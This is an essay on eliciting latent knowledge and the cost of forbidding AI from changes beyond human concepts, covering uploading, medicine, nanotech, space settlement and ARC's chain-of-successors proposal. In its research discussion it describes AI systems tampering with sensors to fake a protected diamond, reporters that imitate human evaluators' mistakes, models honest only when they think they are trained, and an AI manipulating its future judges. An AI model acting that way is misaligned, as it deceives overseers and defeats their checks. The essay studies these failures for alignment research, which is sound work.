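# What it costs to forbid AI from changing the world beyond human concepts

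## Why anyone would keep AI within the reach of human concepts

Overseeing an AI system means checking what it has done and correcting it when it goes wrong, so people have to be able to ask about the results and understand the answers. This is easy enough for ordinary questions, such as whether a patient survived an operation. It is harder with mind uploading, which means copying the working structure of a brain into a computer so that the mind runs there. Two people who knew every detail of the procedure could still disagree about whether the patient had survived it. An AI that brought about many changes like this would leave its overseers with little they could definitely check.

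One proposal is to keep AI from changing the world in ways that human concepts don't cover, so that a question like "is this person alive and well?" still has a clear answer. Depending on how strict the limit is, this might mean giving up mind uploading, much advanced medicine, the settlement of space, and molecular manufacturing (building objects by placing molecules under programmed control).

The idea comes from research on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows, including what its human overseers cannot see. Similar worries are older, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu gave the problem its standard form in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center.

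### A diamond, a camera and a guard nobody can follow

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes the SmartVault, a hypothetical building that protects a diamond. It has far too many sensors and actuators for the owner to operate by hand, so an AI operates them.

The core of this AI is a model that takes in the camera feed and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record if the SmartVault carried those actions out. People watch some of these predicted videos and rate them, and another model learns to predict the ratings. A search procedure then goes through action sequences until it finds one whose video has a high predicted rating. Nobody has to understand the actions, because the raters only need to see a diamond on its pedestal in the video.

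Choosing actions by how good the resulting video looks is convenient, but some action sequence might swap the diamond for a convincing fake, or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good. Nothing in the search favors a plan that actually protects the diamond, and for a difficult task, faking the video may even be easier.

More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues expect them to fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans. They also dislike the arrangement because the owner would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it. And they don't count on everyone declining to build AI that searches through plans humans can't understand, since somebody will want to do it if it works very well.

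They would rather ask the AI. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, its computation must somewhere account for the tampering. In that sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone, and an attached question-answering component (the reporter) could pass this on. The reporter wouldn't have to explain the trick, because answering "no" to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" would be reason enough to reject the plan.

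### Why training on human answers may not produce honest ones

The obvious way to train a reporter is on easy cases. A weak AI runs the vault, so people can tell exactly what happened, and they reward the reporter for matching their answers. They hope it will keep answering correctly when a stronger AI is in charge and they can no longer tell what happened.

Two very different reporters get a perfect score on the easy cases. A "direct translator" restates what the predictor represents in human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the person would be fooled, which is when the owner needs the reporter. If the people supplying the training answers make mistakes, the simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

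Christiano and colleagues go through a series of repairs and look for a case where each one fails. One repair is a penalty on complexity, which is meant to favour a translator over a simulator because the translator only has to contain the correspondence between human concepts and the predictor's internals, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the translator has to grow with the predictor, and the human model has a fixed size, so the penalty favours the simulator once the predictor is large enough.

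Using AI assistants to teach people more science widens the range of cases they can label correctly, but a strong AI might still exploit some fact about transistors that isn't covered by the best science people could be taught within the same computing budget.

### When the two models of the world do not match

*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's post announcing the work, identifies the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Philosophers and computer scientists call the set of things such a model contains its "ontology", and call a difference between two ontologies an ontology mismatch.

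A mild mismatch between the owner's model and the predictor does no harm. The owner's model might have one entry for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead record what is at every point in space. To translate, one searches the points for the diamond and picks the owner's value that fits.

In a worse mismatch, an AI might forecast the course of a society from principles that don't refer to individual people, even though its overseers care about individuals. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where the AI's internals don't correspond to any concept a person would recognise. In the worst case, the model that predicts best has no representation of a "diamond" or a "robber".

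Today's evidence that people could understand an AI's concepts is fairly encouraging. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that neural networks seem to contain much structure that people can interpret, and that different networks largely converge on common internal representations. This evidence is not a guarantee, but the paper's theorem gives the conditions for one.

Suppose two agents make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, and each explains the link between them by some hidden variable. Call the first agent's variable Λ. She can be sure that Λ is a function of whatever hidden variable the other agent uses if, and only if, two things hold:

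- Mediation: given Λ, the observations are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either observation alone fixes Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Temperature is the standard example. Two distant chunks of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so measuring either one reveals it. Once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give no further information about the other. Redundancy is needed because the other agent might use X₁ or X₂ itself as the hidden variable, so Λ has to be recoverable from either. The result still holds with small errors in both conditions.

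Wentworth and Lorell's redundancy condition suggests why questions about familiar situations are easier to ask. Ordinarily, a heartbeat, a conversation and a brain scan all indicate the same thing about whether someone is alive. If the person's mind is run on a computer, these signs no longer match, and a concept that used to translate easily may not translate any more. Wentworth and Lorell aren't writing about uploading, so this applies their condition to a new case.

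Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) study a related breakdown in *Concept frustration*. A concept that people lack creates relationships among the concepts they have, and their existing scheme cannot make those relationships consistent. They detected this in the internal representations of language and vision models.

### Determinate questions

A question is determinate if its right answer would be clear to anyone who understood what had happened. Narrow elicitation is the task of getting honest answers to determinate questions that people already understand. It doesn't include teaching people new concepts or deciding borderline cases.

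People have to be able to understand the outcome, however strange the means. In the discussion below the Alignment Research Center post, Cotra gives the example of a robber who steals a diamond using technology beyond human comprehension. People may never understand the method, but they can tell that the diamond is no longer in the room. If someone instead replaced the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years, it would be far from obvious whether a robbery had taken place.

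We can still ask for an honest report when it is unclear whether a concept applies. One example is a chair version of the ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about a ship whose planks are replaced one by one. You sit on a chair at 7:05, and by 7:06 someone has secretly replaced it, piece by piece, with an identical one. Christiano and colleagues don't need to settle whether it is the same chair, but they insist that "it has been sitting there the whole time and nothing happened to it" is plainly false. The chair looks the same because somebody chose matching parts, and an honest reporter has to distinguish that history from the normal one.

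The strawberry example works the same way. If someone tells an AI to make a strawberry on a plate from scratch, there may be no fact about whether the resulting arrangement of atoms counts as a strawberry, but people can still ask where it came from. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from a seed, which came from another plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. The manufactured one has no such history. If its making involved nothing that people understand, "something beyond your ken happened" would be an acceptable and useful answer.

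Applied to people, the method catches many cases of tampering, but not all. Suppose tiny machines have replaced the part of Bob's brain that recalls facts, and they make him say "Paris" when Alice asks for the capital of France. It would be false to report that he said it because he learned it at school. But if Alice asks for a random number and the machines tip him towards 7, "randomness" is an acceptable answer under the method, because Alice's own picture of Bob contains no more specific explanation for his choice.

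Christiano concedes in the same Alignment Research Center discussion that he has no precise definition of "no ambiguity", which leaves open where determinacy ends. He also avoids sorting whole states of the world into clear and unclear ones. If one room is normal and the next is crazy, questions about the normal room are still easy, and in reality easy and hard questions will be much more mixed together than that.

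Charlie Steiner, another participant, doubts that being "the same diamond" is a property of the diamond itself. He argues that it depends on how people model the world, and that an AI under pressure to optimise may find exactly the cases where the human model fails. Christiano thinks the definition can wait, because the known training strategies fail in cases that nobody would dispute. That seems fair for testing training strategies. Waiting is less reasonable for a rule that an AI has to obey, because the AI will run into the borderline cases whether or not anyone has defined them.

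### From a warning sign to a rule

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow elicitation would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. As long as AI keeps people safe and gives them room to become wiser, later people can decide the hard questions about what to want. The AI needn't answer correctly in border cases, because once it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, they write, "something has already gone wrong". In the Alignment Research Center discussion, Xu adds that the world may grow strange much faster than people can learn to understand it, and that honest answers to narrow questions could give AI systems a reason to keep people's surroundings understandable while those people deliberate.

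This leads naturally to a rule, called the restriction, that AI must not bring about exotic transformations. A change is an exotic transformation if ordinary questions about people and things no longer have definite answers after it, or if it works by means that no human understands. One version of the restriction covers the means an AI uses, another covers the results it produces anywhere, and the third covers only the results for human lives.

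The 2021 report doesn't propose any such ban. It uses the remark about things having gone wrong only to argue that a reporter can be good enough without handling border cases. It also accepts important events taking place beyond human understanding, which a ban on incomprehensible means would not allow. Such a ban would rule out the SmartVault itself, which was built so that the AI could use plans its owner couldn't follow.

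A rule based on a sound warning sign can still forbid something good. If an AI does something to a man that leaves it unclear whether he is alive, we should suspect harm. But the restriction would also stop the AI from uploading a man who asked for it, understood the procedure and looked forward to it, even though the unclarity may be part of what he wanted.

### Where ELK stands in 2026

ELK is still unsolved. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) models the problem with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of cause and effect that also mark an agent's decisions and rewards. An answer is truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. The paper proves that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest agent. An evaluator who makes no mistakes during training may still produce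 an agent that simulates the evaluator, if the evaluator would err on some case outside training. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent will be such a simulator. The proof assumes that the AI and its developers share one set of variables, so it does not address ontology mismatch, and the paper offers no solution to ELK.

The theorem covers training methods that do not favor one agent over another equally capable one, so it does not rule out methods that look inside the network. The Alignment Research Center is now pursuing roughly this kind of method. According to its *Competing with sampling*, the Center has aimed since 2025 to understand a network's outputs better than is possible by running the network on random inputs. Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) describes the plan as finding mechanistic explanations of why a network behaves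 as it does, partly to predict when a model "only tells the truth when it believes it is being trained". He gives the plan about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes the work obsolete.

Others look for partial gains. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under many grades of oversight, so that developers can later ask it to behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) tests a range of techniques on Chinese models that give false answers about censored topics despite often having the facts. Several made the answers more truthful, but none eliminated all the false ones.

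The restriction wouldn't fix any of these problems. It keeps questions answerable, but someone still has to get honest answers. If that can be done, how much value would people give up by holding AI to the restriction, and would they lose it for good or only receive it later? Would an AI that leaves the open questions to people spend most of its time waiting for them? Could it keep pace with rivals that accept no such limit?

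## What the restriction forbids, technology by technology

How much people would give up depends on which exotic transformations the restriction covers. It has three versions:

- The means version: an AI must not use methods that no human understands.
- The results version: an AI must not bring about anything, anywhere, that leaves ordinary questions about people and things without determinate answers.
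- The human-lives version: the same limit on results, but only for human beings and the surroundings they live in.

The results version forbids everything that the human-lives version forbids, and more. An AI could break the means version without breaking either of these, for example by curing a cold with a method nobody can follow. It could also upload someone's mind with a method that every neuroscientist understands, which would break the other two versions but not the means version.

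Any of the three could be permanent or last only until people have made up their minds about a particular technology. An AI would be under the same limits in the meantime, but people would lose much more from a permanent restriction.

### When does a question stop having an answer?

Several commenters on the Alignment Research Center post argued about the distinction that both limits on results depend on. One of them, Ramana Kumar, separated two ways an overseer can fail to answer a question. The facts may be hidden from her, as when a camera still shows a diamond that a thief has taken. Or she may know all the facts but need to think further to decide what the answer should be in such a strange world.

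Cotra replied that work on ELK addresses the hidden facts, not the unresolved questions. She counted her robber's incomprehensible theft among the hidden facts. This counts against the means version, because an overseer who can get an honest answer about the outcome does not have to follow the steps that led to it.

Xu suspected that Kumar's two problems overlapped. He wanted an AI to answer questions about the diamond "no matter how alien the world gets", and he thought it could, because in every state of the world the diamond is either there or not. He suggested treating this as an empirical claim about diamonds. That claim is plausible, but the matching claim about persons is much less so.

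Xu said that a person might be unable to detect the diamond, since tiny robots could filter what she sees, but that this was different from there being no fact about the diamond. Kumar objected that the two kinds of ambiguity are the same unless one first says which observations she may make. For example, perhaps she could disable the robots and look again. Christiano answered that it is easy to imagine a simple universe in which the diamond has plainly stayed put, even though nothing a human could do would reveal it.

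Christiano's picture of a normal room next to a crazy one is probably the best argument for the human-lives version. An AI could do very strange things on the far side of the Moon without anyone on Earth losing track of who is alive. The results version would count the crazy room as a violation even if nobody ever entered it.

Steiner's doubts are a problem for both limits on results. He objects to assuming that people are competent to make every judgement of interest until something goes wrong. He accepts choosing a set of judgements that people are basically competent to make and asking an AI about those. A workable rule would probably have to take his advice and list its questions in advance, such as whether she is alive and whether she is the same woman who went into the clinic.

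### How uploading would work

An upload has to be an emulation, not a simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two. A simulation matches the original's outputs by any method. An emulation matches them by reproducing the original's internal causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If you ask it about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one. A true emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there isn't one.

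To make an emulation, researchers would record the activity of a living brain. After the subject died, they would preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software would trace the neurons from slice to slice, and people would correct its mistakes. The researchers would then build a computer model with the same wiring, adjust it until it reproduced the recorded activity, and connect it to a real or simulated body.

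Every stage has improved since the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation in 2008. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from about $16,500 in the original map of a roundworm's nervous system to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. But no one has yet recorded every spike of nearly every neuron in any animal's brain. Large clusters of graphics chips have run networks of much simplified neurons that approach the human brain in size. It is unclear how much detail a faithful copy needs. Hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells and the diffusion of signalling molecules might all matter.

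Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes what a copied brain can do so far. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, connected a model of a fruit fly's 139,255 neurons to a simulated body, and the fly walked and groomed its antennae. The model has no rules for changing its own connections, so the fly cannot form memories. People hoping to live on as uploads would presumably want to be able to form them.

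According to a summary of *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, faithful emulation is plausible within the decade only for animals with fewer than a million neurons, and a human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that imaging even a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and having people check the tracing another $7–21 billion.

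The Allen Institute, a neuroscience institute in Seattle, thinks a human emulation is "likely a few decades away". Advanced AI could shorten this considerably, and it seems well suited to checking traced neurons. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a Stanford project to build a digital twin of the human brain from five years of new data, and reports doubts about whether this is feasible. A model trained to match such data might still be only a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense.

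### Would the patient survive?

The means version might well allow uploading, since people can understand the procedure at least in outline. The difficult question is whether the patient survives it.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a machine on Earth that destroys his body while recording the state of every cell. It sends the record by radio to Mars, where another machine builds an exact copy out of new matter. The copy remembers pressing the button and has the same shaving cut on his lip. Some people think Parfit has travelled to Mars, while others think he has died.

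In his next version of the story, a newer scanner leaves the original body in one piece but damages its heart, so the man on Earth has a few days to live and can talk to his copy over a video link. The copy promises to look after the children and finish the book. It is now hard to think of the copy as the same man, because when the man on Earth pinches himself, the copy feels nothing.

Parfit imagines a range of operations to test whether the question "Would I survive?" always has a definite answer. In the first, surgeons replace 1% of the cells in his brain and body with exact duplicates. In others they replace 50% or 99%, and in the last they destroy his whole brain and body and build a replica. If the man who wakes up is Parfit after the first operation and someone else after the last, there should be some percentage at which Parfit dies. No experiment could find it, since the patient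 would wake up every time believing that he was Parfit.

Many people would say that he survives all these operations because his memories and character carry over. Parfit responds to this with another range of cases, in which the new cells are increasingly those of Greta Garbo. In the middle, the person who wakes up has some of his memories and some of hers. At the far end, the surgeons have destroyed Parfit and built a replica of Garbo who has no connection with him.

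Parfit concludes that "Will I survive?" is an empty question in the middle cases. He compares it to asking whether some sand is still a heap. If you know how the sand lies, you know everything about it, even if you can't say whether to call it a heap. Likewise, a patient who knows exactly which cells and memories will carry over has nothing further to learn about whether he will survive.

Parfit admits that this is hard to believe, and there are ways to resist it. If each person had a separate soul that was either present or absent, there would be a sharp line somewhere. Parfit thinks surgeons could then discover it, because the patient's psychology would change completely at that point, but he sees no evidence of this. Someone could also insist that there is a sharp line nobody can ever find. That wouldn't help an overseer. The question would still not be determinate, because the answer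 would stay hidden from people who understood everything else.

Parfit nonetheless argues that being destroyed and replicated by the machine is about as good as ordinary survival. If he is right, an AI could leave it indeterminate whether a man survives and still give him nearly everything he wanted from surviving.

### Chalmers on replacing a brain piece by piece

Parfit's copy on Mars has a brain. An upload doesn't, which raises the further question of whether it is conscious at all. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers treats this question separately from whether the upload is the same person as the original.

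Chalmers is fairly optimistic about consciousness. Suppose tiny machines replace a patient's neurons one at a time, each doing exactly what its neuron did. The patient behaves as before and still says he is conscious. If his consciousness disappears along the way, it must either vanish at a single replacement or fade. It is hard to believe that one neuron could make so much difference. If it fades, at some point he might see only in black and white while believing the colours are as bright as ever. Chalmers finds it more plausible that consciousness stays throughout.

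The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce everything neurons do, and it won't persuade anyone who thinks consciousness is essentially biological. An overseer couldn't settle the question by examining the patient either, since we have no "consciousness meter", as Chalmers himself points out.

He has two arguments about identity that support opposite conclusions. Suppose a scan leaves Dave's brain unharmed, so there is now a biological Dave and a digital one. The biological one seems to be Dave. But if the digital one is not Dave while the brain exists, it is odd to think that destroying the brain would turn him into Dave.

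Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with digital parts every month for 100 months. No single replacement seems to kill him, so the fully digital Dave at the end should still be Dave. If he survives the procedure when it takes 100 months, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive it when it takes an hour. And if it takes only a second, it is very close to scanning and destroying the whole brain at once.

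Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive even this, but says he would hesitate before trying it. He is reasonably confident that they would survive gradual replacement. Wiley and Koene (2015) reject the preference for gradual replacement in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, so there is disagreement even about which procedure a cautious patient should choose.

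Philosophers are no closer to agreeing. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that teletransportation is survival, and 31% the view that it is death. The 2020 survey asked about uploading, and more than half chose death. Experts disagree about many questions that have answers, so the split doesn't show that this one has none. But these cases are imaginary, and the philosophers already know every detail an investigator could give them.

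Gradual replacement of a patient's neurons with machines closely resembles a scenario that Christiano and colleagues want an AI to warn people about, in which tiny computers control some of people's neurons. They list it among the ways a future could look fine on camera without being fine. An honest AI could distinguish a willing patient from one controlled against her will by describing who asked for the machines and whether they do what her own neurons would have done, but it still couldn't tell her family whether she had survived.

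Both limits on results therefore rule out uploading people. If the ban is temporary, some people who die while it lasts might still be uploaded later if their brains are preserved. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026), a survey of the alternatives, includes freezing the brain. Chalmers also considers preserving brains for later uploading, but notes that nobody knows whether freezing keeps enough of the information.

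### Medicine that nobody can follow

Most medicine, however advanced, leaves no doubt about whether the patient is alive and healthy. If an AI found a drug that stopped a tumour growing, people could check the tumour. Only the means version of the restriction would hinder this kind of medicine.

Read strictly, the means version would also block much of existing medicine. Doctors gave patients aspirin for some seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane worked out, in 1971, how it reduces inflammation. Surgeons have relied on general anaesthesia since the 1840s, and researchers still argue about how it takes away consciousness. A more sensible means version would require only that people understand a treatment well enough to predict its effects and notice when it goes wrong. That would allow aspirin and any AI treatment that had done well in enough trials, so the means version may then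 forbid little.

In an example from Christiano and colleagues, an AI knows that viruses cause flu, but its overseers think the cause is bad air, or "miasma". Narrow elicitation does not require the AI to explain viruses to them. They could still tell whether a patient had recovered, so either limit on results would allow a vaccine. The strict version of the limit on means would make them wait until they had learned virology.

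Current AI medicine doesn't seriously raise this difficulty. In 2025 researchers published a small trial of rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease. AI had helped choose the drug's biological target and design its molecule. Patients on the highest dose gained some lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost some. Scientists can study the target and the molecule as they would for any other drug.

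The limits on results start to matter when doctors replace parts of the brain, which has begun on a small scale. In 2025 two teams reported trials in which surgeons put dopamine-producing neurons, grown from stem cells, into the brains of people with Parkinson's disease. Those patients are clearly still the same people, because their operations fall at the near end of Parfit's range, where little of the brain is replaced.

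An AI that kept repairing a brain for centuries might eventually replace nearly all of it. Slow repair preserves physical continuity, as in the ship of Theseus, and Parfit contrasts this with the sudden destruction at the far end of his range of cases. Faster repair, or repair with electronic parts, would be a much less clear case. No single operation would turn a clear case into an unclear one, so regulators would have to set an arbitrary limit on the safe side.

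Enhancement has the same problem. Chalmers thinks that a person could survive a complete overhaul of their mind if each step kept reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. Afterward, it might be hard to say whether that person was healthy, because doctors judge a patient's memory against what human memory normally does, and a mind with a wholly different design would have no such standard.

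### Building with molecules

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, popularised molecular manufacturing in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out designs in *Nanosystems* (1992). A programmable machine would hold reactive molecules and bring them together so that they bond only where the designer wants. Many such machines working together could build large objects with very few atoms out of place.

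Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued in 2001 that this was impossible. To steer a reaction, the machine would have to control many atoms at once, and there wouldn't be room for all the "fingers". Atoms would also stick to the fingers and not come off. Drexler replied that his designs needed no such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that position reactive molecules to build proteins. In their published 2003 exchange, Smalley granted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but objected that they work in water and can't make steel or silicon crystals.

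No experiment settled the dispute. A 2006 review for the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well such machines might eventually perform, and nobody has built a general-purpose one since.

Progress has been much faster with proteins, which Drexler suggested as a starting point in 1981. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for designing new proteins by computer. In 2025 he and his collaborators reported AI-designed proteins that protected mice from lethal snake toxins. Protein design lets people specify a molecular shape and then make it, but it is still a long way from a machine that builds arbitrary objects.

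Designed proteins also show that the means version is ambiguous. When a neural network proposes a protein, no one can fully explain why it produced that sequence, but chemists can make the protein, determine its structure and measure what it binds to. The means version forbids the protein if "means" includes the AI's reasoning, but allows it if "means" includes only what happens in the test tube. A molecular factory designed by AI would raise the same question on a larger scale, since engineers might understand each reaction without knowing why the whole arrangement works.

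The products are mostly ordinary. A wrench is still an ordinary tool no matter what machine assembled its atoms. Living things such as the manufactured strawberry are more doubtful, and the results version might forbid them, but that would be a poor reason to give up cheap wrenches as well.

The human-lives version covers molecular machines inside people's bodies, but most of them probably wouldn't affect ordinary questions, just as the machines that nudged Bob's choice of a random number didn't.

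Weapons are the more familiar worry about this technology, but neither limit on results restricts them, because it is still clear who is dead after a bombing.

### Who would settle space?

Machines could settle space long before people arrived. A small automated factory would land on an asteroid or a moon, mine it, build copies of itself and send some of them further out. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-reproducing machines in the 1940s, and a NASA study in 1980 sketched a lunar factory that could copy itself.

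Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock. The closest anyone has come to using local materials in space is an instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover, which made small amounts of oxygen from the Martian atmosphere between 2021 and 2023. Distance is another obstacle. Voyager 1 left Earth in 1977 and is about one light-day away, while the nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light-years away.

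Whether space settlement is exotic depends mostly on the settlers. If they are biological people in sealed habitats, we can ask whether they are alive and well, just as we can on Earth. If they are machines without minds, there is no one whose welfare we need to judge. Uploads and artificial minds are harder to assess. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people may not yet have the concepts to judge whether an alien form of life is morally valuable, and the same could be true of a civilisation descended from our own machines.

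The results version would forbid settlers like that. Read strictly, it may also forbid some AI systems that already exist, since nobody can determine whether they are conscious. The human-lives version would allow the whole settlement, provided the machines left the Earth and its sunlight alone. It would still apply to people who travelled to join the settlers, so an AI could not upload them when they arrived.

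### Which benefits each version removes

| Technology | Means version | Results version | Human-lives version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind uploading | Allows it if people understand the procedure | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| Radical medicine | Forbids treatments that nobody understands | Allows it until replacement or enhancement goes far | Allows it until replacement or enhancement goes far |
| Molecular manufacturing | Forbids designs that nobody understands, which could be most of them | Allows nearly all products, perhaps not copies of living things | Allows it, with some doubt about machines inside people |
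| Space settlement by machines | Allows it if people understand the machines | Allows biological settlers and mindless machines, forbids settlers whose nature is unclear | Allows it if human surroundings stay familiar |

Under the means version, we would lose the most in medicine and manufacturing, where people can usually check the outcome without understanding the method. The human-lives version forbids uploading and the most extreme medicine, but almost nothing else. Extending that limit to the whole universe does little to make people on Earth safer and rules out a future of digital settlers. If the aim is to keep human lives checkable, the human-lives version looks like the best of the three.

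The restriction still forbids uploading, and more research may not be enough to lift that ban. If Parfit is right, there is no further fact about survival for later people to find, and they will have to decide how to regard uploading. Chalmers expects familiarity to be the main influence on their view. He thinks that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who carry on much as before, the belief that the process kills them will come to seem "faintly ridiculous". But people can't gain that familiarity while the restriction stops anyone from undergoing the process.

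## How an AI can act while open questions wait for later people

A temporary restriction gives up less than a permanent one, but only if the AI can do useful work in the meantime and somebody eventually settles the questions it leaves open. An AI that stopped at every unsettled moral question wouldn't get much done. Christiano proposes that the AI gather resources now, without knowing what they are for, and let people choose the purpose later.

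### Goals that don't depend on the answers

In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano contrasts two kinds of AI that learn what a person wants. An ambitious learner works out the person's preferences about the very long run. If humanity disappeared tomorrow, such an AI could rebuild the sort of civilisation people would have wanted. A narrow learner learns only what the person is trying to do now, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone.

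An ambitious learner wouldn't need to leave questions open, because it would work out for itself what people want done about uploading or digital settlers. Christiano considers this very hard. People give inconsistent answers even to simple questions about weighing their own welfare against other people's, and the AI would have to extend those answers to technologies nobody has thought of yet. He thinks it is unclear how to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power.

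Narrow learning is easier but seems to waste the abilities of an AI that could make much better plans than its user. Christiano replies that people already have some open-ended goals, such as staying in control of their AI systems, gaining resources and understanding the world better. An AI could use all its ingenuity to pursue these goals and would "not necessarily be at a significant disadvantage" in ordinary competition, while its users kept control of whatever it gained.

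The AI would still have to learn what "control" means, and it would misjudge the value of some resources. For example, it might invest in farmland for people who turn out to want computers. But almost any plan needs energy, knowledge and security. The report calls these "flexible influence", meaning resources whose final use people can decide later.

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) applies a similar idea to societies. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things, such as health and wealth, that rational people want whatever else they want. A society's equivalents might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. An AI could work towards the first two alone, but the others depend on what everyone else does.

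### A chain of successors

The AI also needs some way to choose between actions. One approach is indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which means defining an AI's goals by what people would conclude under better conditions. Christiano's *Indirect decision theory* gives a short version, in which the utility of a possible world w is:

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after ideal reflection

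*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) had already made the idea precise. Christiano didn't think it was an adequate solution, only that it wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences. One weakness of such definitions is that the person doing the ideal reflection may be very unlike any real person.

In an appendix to its 2021 report on ELK, the Alignment Research Center, or ARC, replaces the ideal judge with a chain of people who might really come to exist:

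1. The AI considers many possible futures. Each contains people its user could hand her decisions to, including tomorrow's versions of herself.
2. The user asks determinate questions about these people. Has she eaten? Has anyone hurt her? Is she really who she appears to be? The user then picks the person whose decisions she would trust most, called H1.
3. H1 picks H2 in the same way, H2 picks H3, and so on. These people don't exist yet, so the AI predicts their choices.
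4. After a great many steps, the AI predicts how much the last person, H-limit, would like each action it could take today, and it takes the one she would like most.

The user only has to compare people one day ahead, which narrow elicitation could help her do. She will usually pick herself, but she could pick someone wiser, or a machine. Hard questions, such as how to judge the distant future, pass to successors who have had longer to think. ARC presents this as a rough sketch. A realistic version would use probabilities instead of single people, and would also give everyone in the chain a say in what happens to the world around them.

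Suppose an AI manages a fortune for a woman called Ana. It could spend all the money today on probes that will fill nearby solar systems with digital minds, or it could buy power stations and general-purpose factories. Ana can't say which is better because she doesn't know whether digital minds are worth creating, but she can compare how each choice would affect her tomorrow. If the AI buys the probes, it will have no money left for food, and she will go hungry. Ana would rather trust the version of herself who has eaten, so she picks that version as H1, the next judge in the chain. H1 then picks an Ana who has started reading about consciousness. Decades later, the chain reaches someone, perhaps not Ana, who understands digital minds well enough to judge whether they are worth creating.

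The AI can't foresee whether she will find digital settlers wonderful or worthless, so suppose it thinks the two are equally likely. If she finds them wonderful, the probes score 100 and the factories 99, because she can still launch probes later and the delay loses only a little. If she finds them worthless, the probes score 0, but the factories still score 99 because she can use them for something else. The probes average 50 and the factories 99, so the AI buys factories.

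More generally, let p be the probability that she will approve, and let d be the share of the value lost by waiting. With payoffs like these, acting now is better only if p is greater than 1 − d. Ana's AI loses 1% by waiting, so it would have to be more than 99% sure that she will approve before launching the probes. If waiting lost 40%, it would only have to be more than 60% sure.

The scoring therefore doesn't forbid exotic transformations. An AI confident enough that people would later approve would launch the probes immediately. Only a separate rule could make it wait for a real person to decide.

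In deciding Ana's own future, the chain works rather like the human-lives version of the restriction. If tomorrow's Ana is an upload, no one can tell today's Ana whether it is still her, so she has good reason to pick a successor she can check. But the chain leaves her free to pick the upload anyway, while the restriction would not let the AI carry out that choice.

### What the AI does in the meantime

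ARC expects an AI only to keep people safe, gather flexible influence for them and use it once they have decided what they want. The AI doesn't have to predict the opinions of distant people in any detail. If one of Ana's factories catches fire, the AI can put the fire out without asking, since almost anyone in the chain would want it to.

The verdicts in the chain are predictions, so the AI doesn't have to stop for each one. But real people have to decide what the resources are ultimately for. For example, the AI can build power stations this year, but it has to wait for someone who can judge whether to use the power for a billion digital minds.

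ARC wants the AI to plan for the far future only if it is competing with AI that seeks power for itself. An aligned AI needn't try to influence the far future if no AI can. If a rival can, ARC hopes that an equally capable aligned AI could use the same reasoning about power. This is known as the strategy-stealing assumption.

An AI with this goal might find it easier to make later people content than to make them powerful, and it could earn a good verdict by persuading H-limit to be happy with very little. To prevent this, ARC wants the people who judge a future to be different from the people who live in it, so that the AI gains nothing by manipulating the residents. ARC acknowledges serious complications, especially that the judges may not share the residents' preferences.

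### What it costs to keep people safe and wait

The design assumes that the AI can do basic reasoning about what people want, and that people are basically reasonable. It also assumes that it is relatively easy to keep people safe and fairly happy while the AI carries out complex plans to gain influence, and that people will accept a future in which AI mostly looks after the basics until they have worked out what is good.

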